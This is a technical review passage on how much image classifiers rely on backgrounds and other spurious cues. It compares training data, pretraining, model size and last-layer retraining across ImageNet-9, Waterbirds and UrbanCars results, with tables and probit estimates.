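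A model can be trained to agree more with people without losing accuracy. Fel and colleagues trained a vision transformer to match the ClickMe maps while it learned to classify. Its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, its maps showed far less use of context, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4%. This kind of training may not suit every architecture. Knights (2026, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*) made a ViT-B/16's attention more human-like by training it on records of where people looked, but an equivalent procedure reduced both accuracy and agreement with people in a ResNet-50.

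### Why maps and noise tests disagree

In the study by Linsley and colleagues, the attribution maps of adversarially trained ResNets best match the image regions that people find important. Yet on RIVAL10 these networks are the most sensitive to background noise relative to object noise. One likely reason is that adversarial training changes how a network responds to small changes in pixels, which is what the maps measure. Singla and colleagues cite evidence that such networks are easier to interpret. Their maps could therefore look more human even if the networks rely on the background just as much.

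The RIVAL10 researchers found a similar mismatch with Grad-CAM, a method that makes maps from a network's internal features. The maps overlapped the objects about equally in all the models, even though the models differed widely in relative foreground sensitivity. A map shows which parts of the image are important to the prediction, but two models with the same map can differ in how easily background changes alter their answers.

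Noise tests measure such changes directly, but like tests with plain backgrounds, they can miss the harm from a misleading scene. A model could do well with a noisy background and still fail when the new background clearly shows a scene typical of another class.

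## Varying training data and pretraining while holding the rest fixed

Published models rarely differ in only one way. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 points over DINOv2 on ObjectNet, a test of objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places. But DINOv3 is also larger than DINOv2 and was trained on more images with a revised method, so the gain could come from any of these changes. The ImageNet-9 comparison in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* has the same problem, because its networks differ in size and pretraining data as well as design.

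Testing more models is of limited help in separating the effect of accuracy from that of size, because few small models are among the most accurate. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by changing one factor and keeping the others the same.

### The same network trained on ImageNet and on IN-9L

In the ImageNet-9 comparison by Xiao and colleagues, ResNet-50 had a gap of 14.3 points after training on IN-9L and 6.0 points after training on all of ImageNet. The gap is also smaller in probits (0.21 against 0.58), so compression of the accuracy scale cannot explain the difference.

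The IN-9L and ImageNet versions are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds (75.6% and 76.3%), but on backgrounds from the right class the IN-9L version scores 89.9% and the ImageNet version 82.3%. The gap between the two kinds of background is smaller for the ImageNet version mainly because a background from the right class helps it less.

The difference in labels could explain some of the probit difference, though probably not all of it, because the ImageNet version can also make errors by choosing one of the 630 classes outside the nine broad ones. If the IN-9L version lost the same share of its correct answers in this way on both kinds of background, enough to lower its 89.9% accuracy to 82.3%, its gap would fall only to 13.1 points, but in probits it would fall from 0.58 to 0.43.

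*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) scores models more fairly by adding up an ImageNet model's probabilities within each of the nine broad classes, so that both kinds of model choose among the same nine answers.

### Finer classes, more images and adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the difference. One was that finer classes make a network rely on the object. Two dog breeds may appear in similar places, so the background does little to tell them apart. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine broad ones, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same photographs with the labels merged to different degrees. The network trained with all 144 classes had a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than the gap of the network trained with nine, and it was less accurate on the original photographs.

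All 144 classes in this experiment belong to the nine broad classes, so it leaves out ImageNet classes such as "seashore" and "valley", which may matter most. A network trained to recognise seashores as a separate class may be less likely to treat a seashore as evidence for a bird. The separate labels in ImageNet-21k may help for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that training data from other classes could be responsible for the lower reliance on backgrounds.

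The second possible explanation was the number of images. The researchers trained networks on subsets of the 144-class collection, the largest of which was 16 times the size of the smallest. More images raised accuracy on every test set but left the gap almost unchanged in percentage points.

In their results, moving from ImageNet-9 to the roughly four times larger IN-9L seems to teach the network much more about objects without weakening its use of backgrounds. Accuracy on the original photographs rises from 86.0% to 96.3%, and background-only accuracy also rises, from 40.5% to 43.6%. The gap does fall from 20.2 to 14.3 points, but in probits it rises slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58.

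A design change can have the same effect. *OAMixer* (2022) trained a small transformer, DeiT-T, on ImageNet-9 with and without a component that uses object labels to control how image patches exchange information. With labels from a model trained on ImageNet, the component raised accuracy on the original photographs from 70.6% to 82.0%. The background gap fell from 23.8 to 21.9 points. In probits, it fell only from 0.60 to 0.59.

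Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but it did not reduce the gap. This fits the noise tests on RIVAL10, where adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity.

### Training on random backgrounds

Changing the backgrounds in the training images had a much larger effect. Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on different versions of ImageNet-9 and tested each network on every version. The last column of the table gives accuracy on Only-BG-T, where random guessing is 11.1% accurate.

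| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% |

The network trained on Mixed-Rand has almost the same accuracy on all three kinds of composite. The training images in Mixed-Next always show insects, for example, on backgrounds from one particular other class, so the network trained on them learned the false rule that those backgrounds indicate insects. It does worse than chance on backgrounds alone, and it is less accurate when the background matches the object than when the background is random.

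Training on Mixed-Rand lowers accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points. Training on Mixed-Same lowers it by 10.9 points, even though that network uses backgrounds heavily. Most of the drop with Mixed-Rand therefore probably comes from training only on cut-and-pasted images, which look different from ordinary photographs, rather than from ignoring the background.

If so, adding ordinary photographs to the training set should recover much of the lost accuracy. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) trained a network on both original photographs and Mixed-Rand composites, and penalised it when its loss differed between the two versions of a photograph. This improved accuracy on both the originals and the composites.

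### Changing backgrounds in self-supervised training

The same approach can raise accuracy on all of ImageNet. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) applied it to three self-supervised methods, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. Each method makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains a network to give the copies similar representations. Because both copies usually show the same background, the network can match them without learning much about the object.

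The researchers used an object detector trained without human labels to separate objects from backgrounds. In a fraction of the training images, they then changed the background in one of three ways:

- **Removal:** they painted the background a shade of grey.
- **Random replacement:** they used a background from another photograph.
- **Matched swaps:** they gave the two copies different backgrounds and added a different image with the same background as one of the copies.

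The third method works only with MoCo-v2, which also trains the network to distinguish each photograph from a set of others. A network that matches images by their backgrounds would confuse the added image with the copy, which the loss would penalise.

All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. After self-supervised training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a linear classifier on images with unaltered backgrounds. The probit gaps are calculated from the published accuracies.

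| Training method | Backgrounds in training | ImageNet accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap (probits) | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Unchanged | 76.4% | 7.3 | 0.29 | 16.3% |
| MoCo-v2 | Unchanged | 67.7% | 11.1 | 0.36 | 14.8% |
| MoCo-v2 | Matched swaps | 69.5% | 3.8 | 0.17 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | Unchanged | 72.7% | 6.6 | 0.26 | 12.7% |
| BYOL | Random | 73.9% | 4.6 | 0.23 | 11.5% |
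| SwAV | Unchanged | 72.2% | 10.9 | 0.36 | 15.8% |
| SwAV | Random | 73.4% | 9.3 | 0.36 | 17.6% |

Changing the training backgrounds raises ImageNet accuracy for all three methods but does not always reduce background reliance. With matched swaps, MoCo-v2's probit gap falls by half and its background-only accuracy drops. With random backgrounds, SwAV's gap shrinks in percentage points but not in probits, and its background-only accuracy rises. SwAV seems to have become better at using the object without relying less on the background.

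Longer training raises ImageNet accuracy but does not reliably reduce the gap. Increasing MoCo-v2's training from 220 to 800 passes through the data raised its accuracy to 71.0% and lowered its gap by 1.1 points. For BYOL, going from 300 to 1,000 passes raised accuracy to 73.8%, but the gap grew from 6.6 to 9.1 points. For SwAV, going from 100 to 800 passes raised accuracy to 74.9%, and the gap grew by 0.5 points. The researchers conclude that these methods learn little background invariance from longer training alone.

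Changing the backgrounds barely affected accuracy in supervised training, where the best result was 76.6%, compared with 76.4% with unchanged backgrounds. It also did not help RotNet, a self-supervised method that trains a network to tell which way up an image is. Ryali and colleagues suggest that background changes help most when a method compares images, because it could otherwise easily match them by their backgrounds.

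### ForAug

Background replacement can also help supervised training, at least with some network designs. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks on ImageNet with and without a more elaborate form of it. They automatically cut out each object and filled the hole it left. During training, they pasted objects onto these filled backgrounds at varying sizes and positions, and mixed the results with ordinary photographs.

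ImageNet accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +4.5 points. The original vision transformers gained the most, while ResNet-50 gained 0.5. The gain also depended on the rest of the training recipe. ViT-B gained 6.0 points with only basic alterations to the training images and gained nothing with much stronger ones.

The recombined images improved accuracy only when mixed with ordinary photographs. In a step-by-step test with ViT-S, training on the recombined images alone gave 68.7% accuracy, compared with 79.1% from standard training. Adding ordinary photographs raised it to 81.2%. This is further evidence that Mixed-Rand training loses accuracy mainly because it uses only composites.

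For ViT-S, more than two-thirds of ForAug's gain over standard training came without breaking the link between object and background, perhaps because ForAug also varies the objects' size and position. Accuracy was 80.7% when each object appeared only on backgrounds from its own class and 81.4% when backgrounds could come from any class.

Nauen and colleagues report that ForAug reduces the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds in ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal, especially for transformers. They also used the test by Fatima and colleagues, which pastes an object onto either its own filled-in scene or a random one. For the largest objects, placed in the centre, ForAug reduced the drop for all ten networks, from an average of 0.43 probits to 0.34.

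Two of these networks show that background reliance can fall while ImageNet accuracy barely changes. With ForAug, the drop shrank from 0.40 to 0.31 probits for DeiT-S and from 0.42 to 0.36 for DeiT-B, while accuracy fell by 0.1 points for DeiT-S and did not change for DeiT-B.

### Model size with the training data fixed

The networks that Nauen and colleagues trained without ForAug can also be used to test the effect of model size. Networks in the same family were trained on the same images with nearly the same recipe, and each result is averaged over three training runs. The table shows how much accuracy falls, in probits, when a centred object moves from its own scene to a random one. The images are 224 pixels wide, and the last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

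| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Drop, 112-pixel objects | Drop, 84-pixel objects | Drop, 56-pixel objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.1% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| ViT-B | 77.6% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ViT-L | 75.3% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| DeiT-S | 80.1% | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| DeiT-B | 81.9% | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| DeiT-L | 79.3% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Swin-Ti | 77.9% | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
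| Swin-S | 79.4% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Larger networks do not consistently rely less on the scene. For the largest objects, the drop in accuracy grows slightly with each increase in network size, although some of these differences are within the variation between training runs. For the smallest objects, larger ViTs have much smaller drops, partly because they recognise fewer objects even in the right scene (32.8% for ViT-L against 40.5% for ViT-S).

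The comparisons are most useful when the larger network is also more accurate on ImageNet. From DeiT-S to DeiT-B and from Swin-Ti to Swin-S, the drop changes little, though it shrinks slightly for small objects. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, the drop grows at every object size. Each step adds at most two points of ImageNet accuracy, so these comparisons could miss a gradual improvement over a wider range of accuracy.

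The ViTs also show why the effect of size is hard to isolate. ImageNet accuracy falls from ViT-S to ViT-L, probably because the larger networks need more data or a different training recipe. Holding the training data fixed can therefore put large models at a disadvantage, but giving them more data changes a second factor.

### Pretraining objectives with the same data

*LeVLJEPA* compares three encoders trained on the same 92 million captioned images. Each processed 819 million images, counting repeats, and they differed only in their training objective. InfoNCE and SigLIP train a model to distinguish matching captions from non-matching ones, while LeVLJEPA trains it to predict the representation of the matching caption.

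LeVLJEPA had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-9, with 91.0% on Mixed-Same and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand. But its background gap was 0.51 probits, compared with 0.50 for InfoNCE and 0.46 for SigLIP, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The new objective seems to help the encoder recognise objects on any background, but there is no sign that it reduces the background's influence.

The pretraining objective had a larger effect on zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from 42.5% for LeVLJEPA to 50.8% for SigLIP. The ImageNet-9 test instead used a linear classifier. Dreyer and colleagues found with CLIP that such a classifier can rely more on things that usually appear with the object, so part of the ImageNet-9 gap may come from the added classifier and not from pretraining.

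### Changing which objects appear together

Other objects in the scene are part of the background too, and a model can learn to expect them. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical a pair of objects is by comparing how often they appear in the same COCO photograph with how often they would by chance:

typicality = log[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))] / −log *p*(*a*, *b*)

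Here *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares of photographs that contain each object, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contains both. The score is 0 if the objects appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. A toaster forms a typical pair with a microwave but not with a car.

The researchers tested classifiers, object detectors and vision-language assistants on photographs of the same kinds of objects in typical and atypical contexts. The five models in their main comparison scored 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower in atypical contexts. More pretraining data did not narrow this gap. Larger models had a smaller gap, though some of the narrowing could be because higher scores leave less room for a difference in percentage points. The objects in atypical contexts may also be smaller or harder to see, which could explain part of the gap.

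Gairola and colleagues tested whether the training images were responsible by pasting extra objects into them, favouring objects that rarely appear with the main one. Compared with standard training, this reduced the difference by up to 1.6 points on COCO photographs and up to 23.0 points on computer-generated scenes, without lowering overall accuracy. The much smaller effect on photographs suggests that most of the difference there has other causes, or that pasting objects does not fully teach a model to handle unusual combinations of objects.

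## Fine-tuning on data where the background predicts the label

Nobody knows exactly how often the background agrees with the label in ImageNet. Researchers can control this frequency by building a training set of cut-out objects placed on chosen backgrounds. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on this set and test it on objects whose background conflicts with the label. These experiments mainly measure how readily a model learns a new background cue, which may differ from how much it relies on the backgrounds it saw in ImageNet.

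### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, with these numbers of training images:

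| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background agrees with the label in 95% of the 4,795 images, so a model that used only the background would be wrong on only 240. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and background where the model does worst. The worst group is usually one of the two in which bird and background conflict.

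Average accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. The two-cue model shows how, if the background agrees with the label in 95% of images:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object evidence *m* | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Background evidence *b* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy, background agrees | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy, background conflicts | 81.6% | 69.1% |
| Average accuracy | 92.7% | 97.4% |

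The second classifier recognises the bird better, but its reliance on the background has increased more. Its average accuracy improves because images in which the bird and background conflict are rare.

When the background predicts the label, using it can improve a model's accuracy on test data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regularised linear regression has a trade-off between relying less on a spurious cue and having lower error on such test data.

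Worst-group accuracy depends on more than background reliance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a model may favour the answer "landbird" on any background. Like the accuracy gap, worst-group accuracy can improve just because a model recognises birds better.

### When a larger model does worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that making a model larger can lower its worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, they turned the output of a frozen ResNet-18 into random features and trained classifiers on them, giving the rare groups extra weight. They made the classifiers larger by using more features. The best small classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while those large enough to fit every training image reached at most 57.6%.

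They attribute this to memorisation. A large model can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions, but memorising those doesn't help it classify new images of waterbirds on land. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so the extra weight on the rare groups pushes it to rely on the bird.

This explanation requires the background to agree with the label in a large majority of images and to be easier for the model to recognise than the object. Suppose the best rule based on the bird gets 10% of the training images wrong. A model using this rule would have to memorise about 480 images, compared with 240 for the background rule. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, the model will use the background.

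The same reasoning suggests why discarding images works better than reweighting them. If researchers keep only 56 images from each group, the background rule misclassifies 112 of the 224 images and the bird rule only about 22. Giving the rare groups extra weight leaves the number of exceptions to each rule unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding images from the common groups gave large models good worst-group accuracy.

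### Larger models with better pretraining

The memorisation result does not apply to all large models. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of whole networks, using ordinary training without extra weight on rare groups. On Waterbirds, larger pretrained networks consistently had better worst-group accuracy, and ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than ResNet-18. For networks trained from scratch, size made little difference.

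The two studies increased model size in different ways. Adding random features to a frozen ResNet-18 gives the classifier more capacity to memorise but no new information about birds, whereas a pretrained ResNet-152 has also learned better features from ImageNet. The studies also trained their models differently. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size, so it could not fall as far in larger models.

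Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, separated the effects of model size and pretraining data more clearly. They fine-tuned three sizes of vision transformer and three sizes of BiT, a convolutional network, after pretraining on either ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k. They also swapped each bird's background between land and water. "Consistency" is the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the swap.

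| Model | Pretraining | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | ImageNet | 83.4% | 41.8% | 71.1% |
| Transformer, small | ImageNet | 84.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| Transformer, base | ImageNet | 85.9% | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| BiT R50x1 | ImageNet | 86.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% |
| BiT R101x1 | ImageNet | 87.3% | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| BiT R50x3 | ImageNet | 87.0% | 60.3% | 77.8% |
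| Transformer, tiny | ImageNet-21k | 89.5% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| Transformer, small | ImageNet-21k | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Transformer, base | ImageNet-21k | 96.8% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| BiT R101x1 | ImageNet-21k | 94.1% | 77.5% | 92.2% |
| BiT R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 94.9% | 80.5% | 92.9% |

With ImageNet-21k pretraining, larger models in both families do better on all three measures. With ImageNet pretraining, size doesn't reliably help. The base transformer has higher average accuracy than the small one but lower worst-group accuracy, and the same is true of BiT R50x3 compared with the narrower R50x1. These drops in worst-group accuracy are only two or three points, and repeated runs of the ImageNet-21k models varied by up to about two points, so the drops are weak evidence that size hurts.

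Extra pretraining helps much more, raising worst-group accuracy by 12 to 20 points for BiT and by 30 to 45 for the transformers. The BiT comparison better isolates the effect of pretraining, because the two sets of transformers also differed in how the pretraining images were altered.

The base transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k also fits every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet it recognises 89.3% of new birds in its worst group. A model that can memorise exceptions can therefore still learn to recognise the bird. Good pretraining probably removes the second condition for the memorisation result, since it makes the bird easier to recognise.

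### What retraining the last layer shows

A model can fail on waterbirds on land because it represents the bird poorly, or because it represents the bird well but gives the background too much weight. To investigate this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested it with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of *b*, calculated from the accuracies they reported.

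| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey | Difference (probits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background agrees in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 0.22 |
| Background agrees in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% | 0.89 |
| Background agrees in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% | 1.85 |
| All backgrounds grey | 75.2% | 95.5% | 1.01 |

The network recognises birds on grey backgrounds about equally well in every case. A stronger link between background and label increases the background's influence but hardly weakens what the network learns about birds. Training on grey backgrounds does not make the network ignore scenes, and neither did training on black backgrounds in the ImageNet-9 experiments.

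Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a composite is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the two-cue model's assumption that evidence from the bird and evidence from the background are added together, at least on Waterbirds.

If the features already describe the bird well, a new final layer should be enough to correct the model. The method has three steps:

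1. Fine-tune the whole network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final layer, which turns the network's features into a label, and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new final layer on a small set of other images with equal numbers from all four groups.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that training a new final layer raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst group, reached 90.6%, and training a new final layer on that network did not improve accuracy further. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by weighting the features better rather than by learning better ones.

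Removing the background from test images gives a similar result. Rubinstein and colleagues brought pretrained models close to 100% accuracy on Waterbirds this way without retraining, although one version of their method needs the true label.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover features that a network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a simple handwritten digit above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks used only the digit. After the last layer was retrained, they could classify the lower picture well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

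*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) supports this distinction. Alavi fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with both a background cue and a watermark cue. Retraining only the last layer on images with both cues randomised raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial cues, retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network.

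### Which pretrained models do best?

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds, varying the architecture and pretraining. Before they retrained the last layer, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, with little relation to their average accuracy. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy across models. More accurate models thus had better information about the bird, but before retraining they did not always use it when the background did not match the bird.

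We can roughly estimate how much each cue contributes from the figures for two of their models. Retraining the last layer raises worst-group accuracy from 88.9% to 97.2% for ConvNeXt-L, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and from 68.8% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. If retraining removes the influence of the background without changing the object evidence, *m* is 1.91 and *b* is 0.69 for ConvNeXt-L, while *m* is 1.35 and *b* is 0.86 for ResNet-50. On that assumption, about three-quarters of ConvNeXt-L's advantage before retraining comes from stronger use of the bird and the rest from weaker use of the background. The bird's share falls to about 60% with the paper's other figure for the retrained ResNet-50, 92.9%.

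Architecture alone mattered little. Before retraining, the convolutional ConvNeXt-L had a worst-group accuracy almost equal to the 89.3% of the base transformer in the study by Ghosal and colleagues. Among ResNet-50s, supervised pretraining worked best, three self-supervised methods came close, and training from random initial parameters worked badly.

Waterbirds is a poor test of whether better pretraining teaches a model to ignore backgrounds in general, because many of its bird species are also classes in ImageNet-21k. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached a worst-group accuracy of 94% with just a new final layer, and fine-tuning the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of how well models learn features.

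They also trained a classifier to identify the background from each network's features. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to identify. A network can therefore keep information about the background even if its final layer gives that information little weight.

For zero-shot models, background reliance can change with almost no change in ImageNet accuracy. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) argue that CLIP models confuse objects with backgrounds because they have learned little about where things are in an image. Their model, CLIPpy, starts from a self-supervised image encoder and keeps the strongest response across image locations instead of using a class token. Trained on the same 12 million captioned images, CLIPpy reached 45.3% on ImageNet and the researchers' own CLIP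 model reached 46.0%. They report that CLIPpy is at least as robust on Waterbirds as supervised models trained with special methods.

### Two shortcuts at once

Reducing a model's use of the background may lead it to use another cue instead. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* tests this with UrbanCars, a dataset of images in which a car and a second object are pasted onto a background. The model must tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in urban scenes, such as alleys, beside urban objects, such as fire hydrants. Country cars usually appear on forest roads beside cows or horses. The background and the second object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

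An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual, 11.2 when only the accompanying object was unusual, and 69.2 when both were. The combined loss is so large because one helpful cue can make up for one misleading cue, but two misleading cues can together outweigh the car's appearance.

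With the companion added, the two-cue model can be used to estimate the evidence from each source. As with the background, reversing the companion changes the probit value by twice its evidence. For the standard network, the estimates are 1.01 for the car, 0.83 for the background and 0.75 for the companion. They predict 99.5% accuracy when the background and companion both agree with the car, compared with the 99.2% implied by the published figures.

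The table applies the same calculation to several training methods. The last three columns do not appear in the paper.

| Training method | Loss, unusual background | Loss, unusual companion | Loss, both unusual | Background evidence | Companion evidence | Car evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| CutMix | 45.0 points | 4.8 points | 86.5 points | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
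| EIIL | 4.2 points | 24.7 points | 44.9 points | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Group DRO, companion labels | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.58 |

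CutMix, a common method that pastes part of one training image into another, increases background reliance. EIIL uses the predictions of a briefly trained network to guess which images have unusual cues. After one pass through the data, that network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time, so EIIL mostly corrects for the background.

The paper concludes that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on the other. For EIIL, the estimates suggest instead that the usual background no longer makes up for a misleading companion. EIIL's accuracy loss with an unusual companion more than doubles, although the companion's influence does not grow. The same applies to group DRO with background labels, where the companion's influence rises by only 0.08. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* notes in its appendix that UrbanCars has only 500 test images, so each estimate is uncertain by about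 0.1.

Alavi proves that this can happen in a linear model that adds up evidence from the different cues, and confirms it on Waterbirds with watermarks. Randomising the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. The average changes in a CLIP ViT-B/16 were in the same directions.

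The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoids the trade-off. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and another classifier that sets each layer's weight. Alavi randomised both cues in the training images and so reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 20.0% for standard training.

### From planted cues to ImageNet

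Results from datasets with two planted backgrounds may not carry over to ImageNet. In Waterbirds, a land or water background predicts the right label 95% of the time. In ImageNet, a beach can fit several of the 1,000 classes, and some classes have no typical background. Fine-tuning on a few thousand composite images can also preserve most of what the network learned in pretraining, so training a new final layer may be enough to correct its reliance on the background. A network trained on ImageNet from scratch may have learned features that mix object and scene.

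Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of ImageNet models reduced their reliance on backgrounds, but *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* suggests that the benefit can be much smaller than on Waterbirds. In that paper, retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with changed backgrounds reduced the ImageNet-9 background gap only from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while Last Layer Ensemble reduced it to 3.8. In the original ImageNet-9 experiments, training a whole network on random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap.

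The paper also reports trade-offs between shortcuts on ImageNet, but many are tiny. For example, training against watermarks raised the background gap by 0.15 points, or about six of ImageNet-9's 4,050 test images. Training on changed backgrounds seemed to increase the use of watermarks to recognise cartons, but the difference comes from three of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of cartons.

The differences between pretrained models are larger. SWAG models are trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, and MAE is a self-supervised method that trains models to fill in hidden patches of images. The texture column shows how much accuracy drops when photographs are repainted in the style of other images.

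| Model | Pretraining and adaptation | ImageNet accuracy | Background gap (points) | Watermark loss (points) | Texture loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet only | 81.1% | 5.4 | 6.7 | 62.6 |
| ViT-B | SWAG, new final layer | 81.9% | 10.4 | 7.8 | 67.3 |
| ViT-B | SWAG, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 4.4 | 5.4 | 67.0 |
| ViT-B | MAE, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 65.2 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet only | 79.7% | 6.5 | 6.1 | 61.4 |
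| ViT-L | SWAG, new final layer | 85.1% | 7.3 | 5.7 | 60.3 |
| ViT-L | SWAG, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L | MAE, fine-tuned | 86.0% | 3.5 | 4.4 | 62.5 |
| ViT-L | CLIP, OpenAI's data, zero-shot | 76.6% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 61.3 |
| ViT-L | CLIP, LAION-400M, zero-shot | 72.8% | 4.5 | 4.9 | 56.9 |

Pretraining on billions of images does not by itself shrink the background gap. With the same SWAG pretraining, ViT-B has a gap of 10.4 points when only the final layer is trained on ImageNet and 4.4 points when the whole network is. The zero-shot CLIP models have smaller gaps than the ImageNet-only ViT-L despite their lower ImageNet accuracy, so a more accurate model does not always have a smaller gap.

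The fine-tuned SWAG and MAE models lose less accuracy than the ImageNet-only models when the background changes or a watermark appears, but more when the texture changes. The larger texture loss doesn't necessarily mean that they rely more on texture. The fine-tuned SWAG ViT-L correctly classifies 24.6% of the repainted photographs, compared with 18.2% for the ImageNet-only ViT-L. It loses more accuracy because its advantage over the ImageNet-only model is even larger on ordinary photographs.
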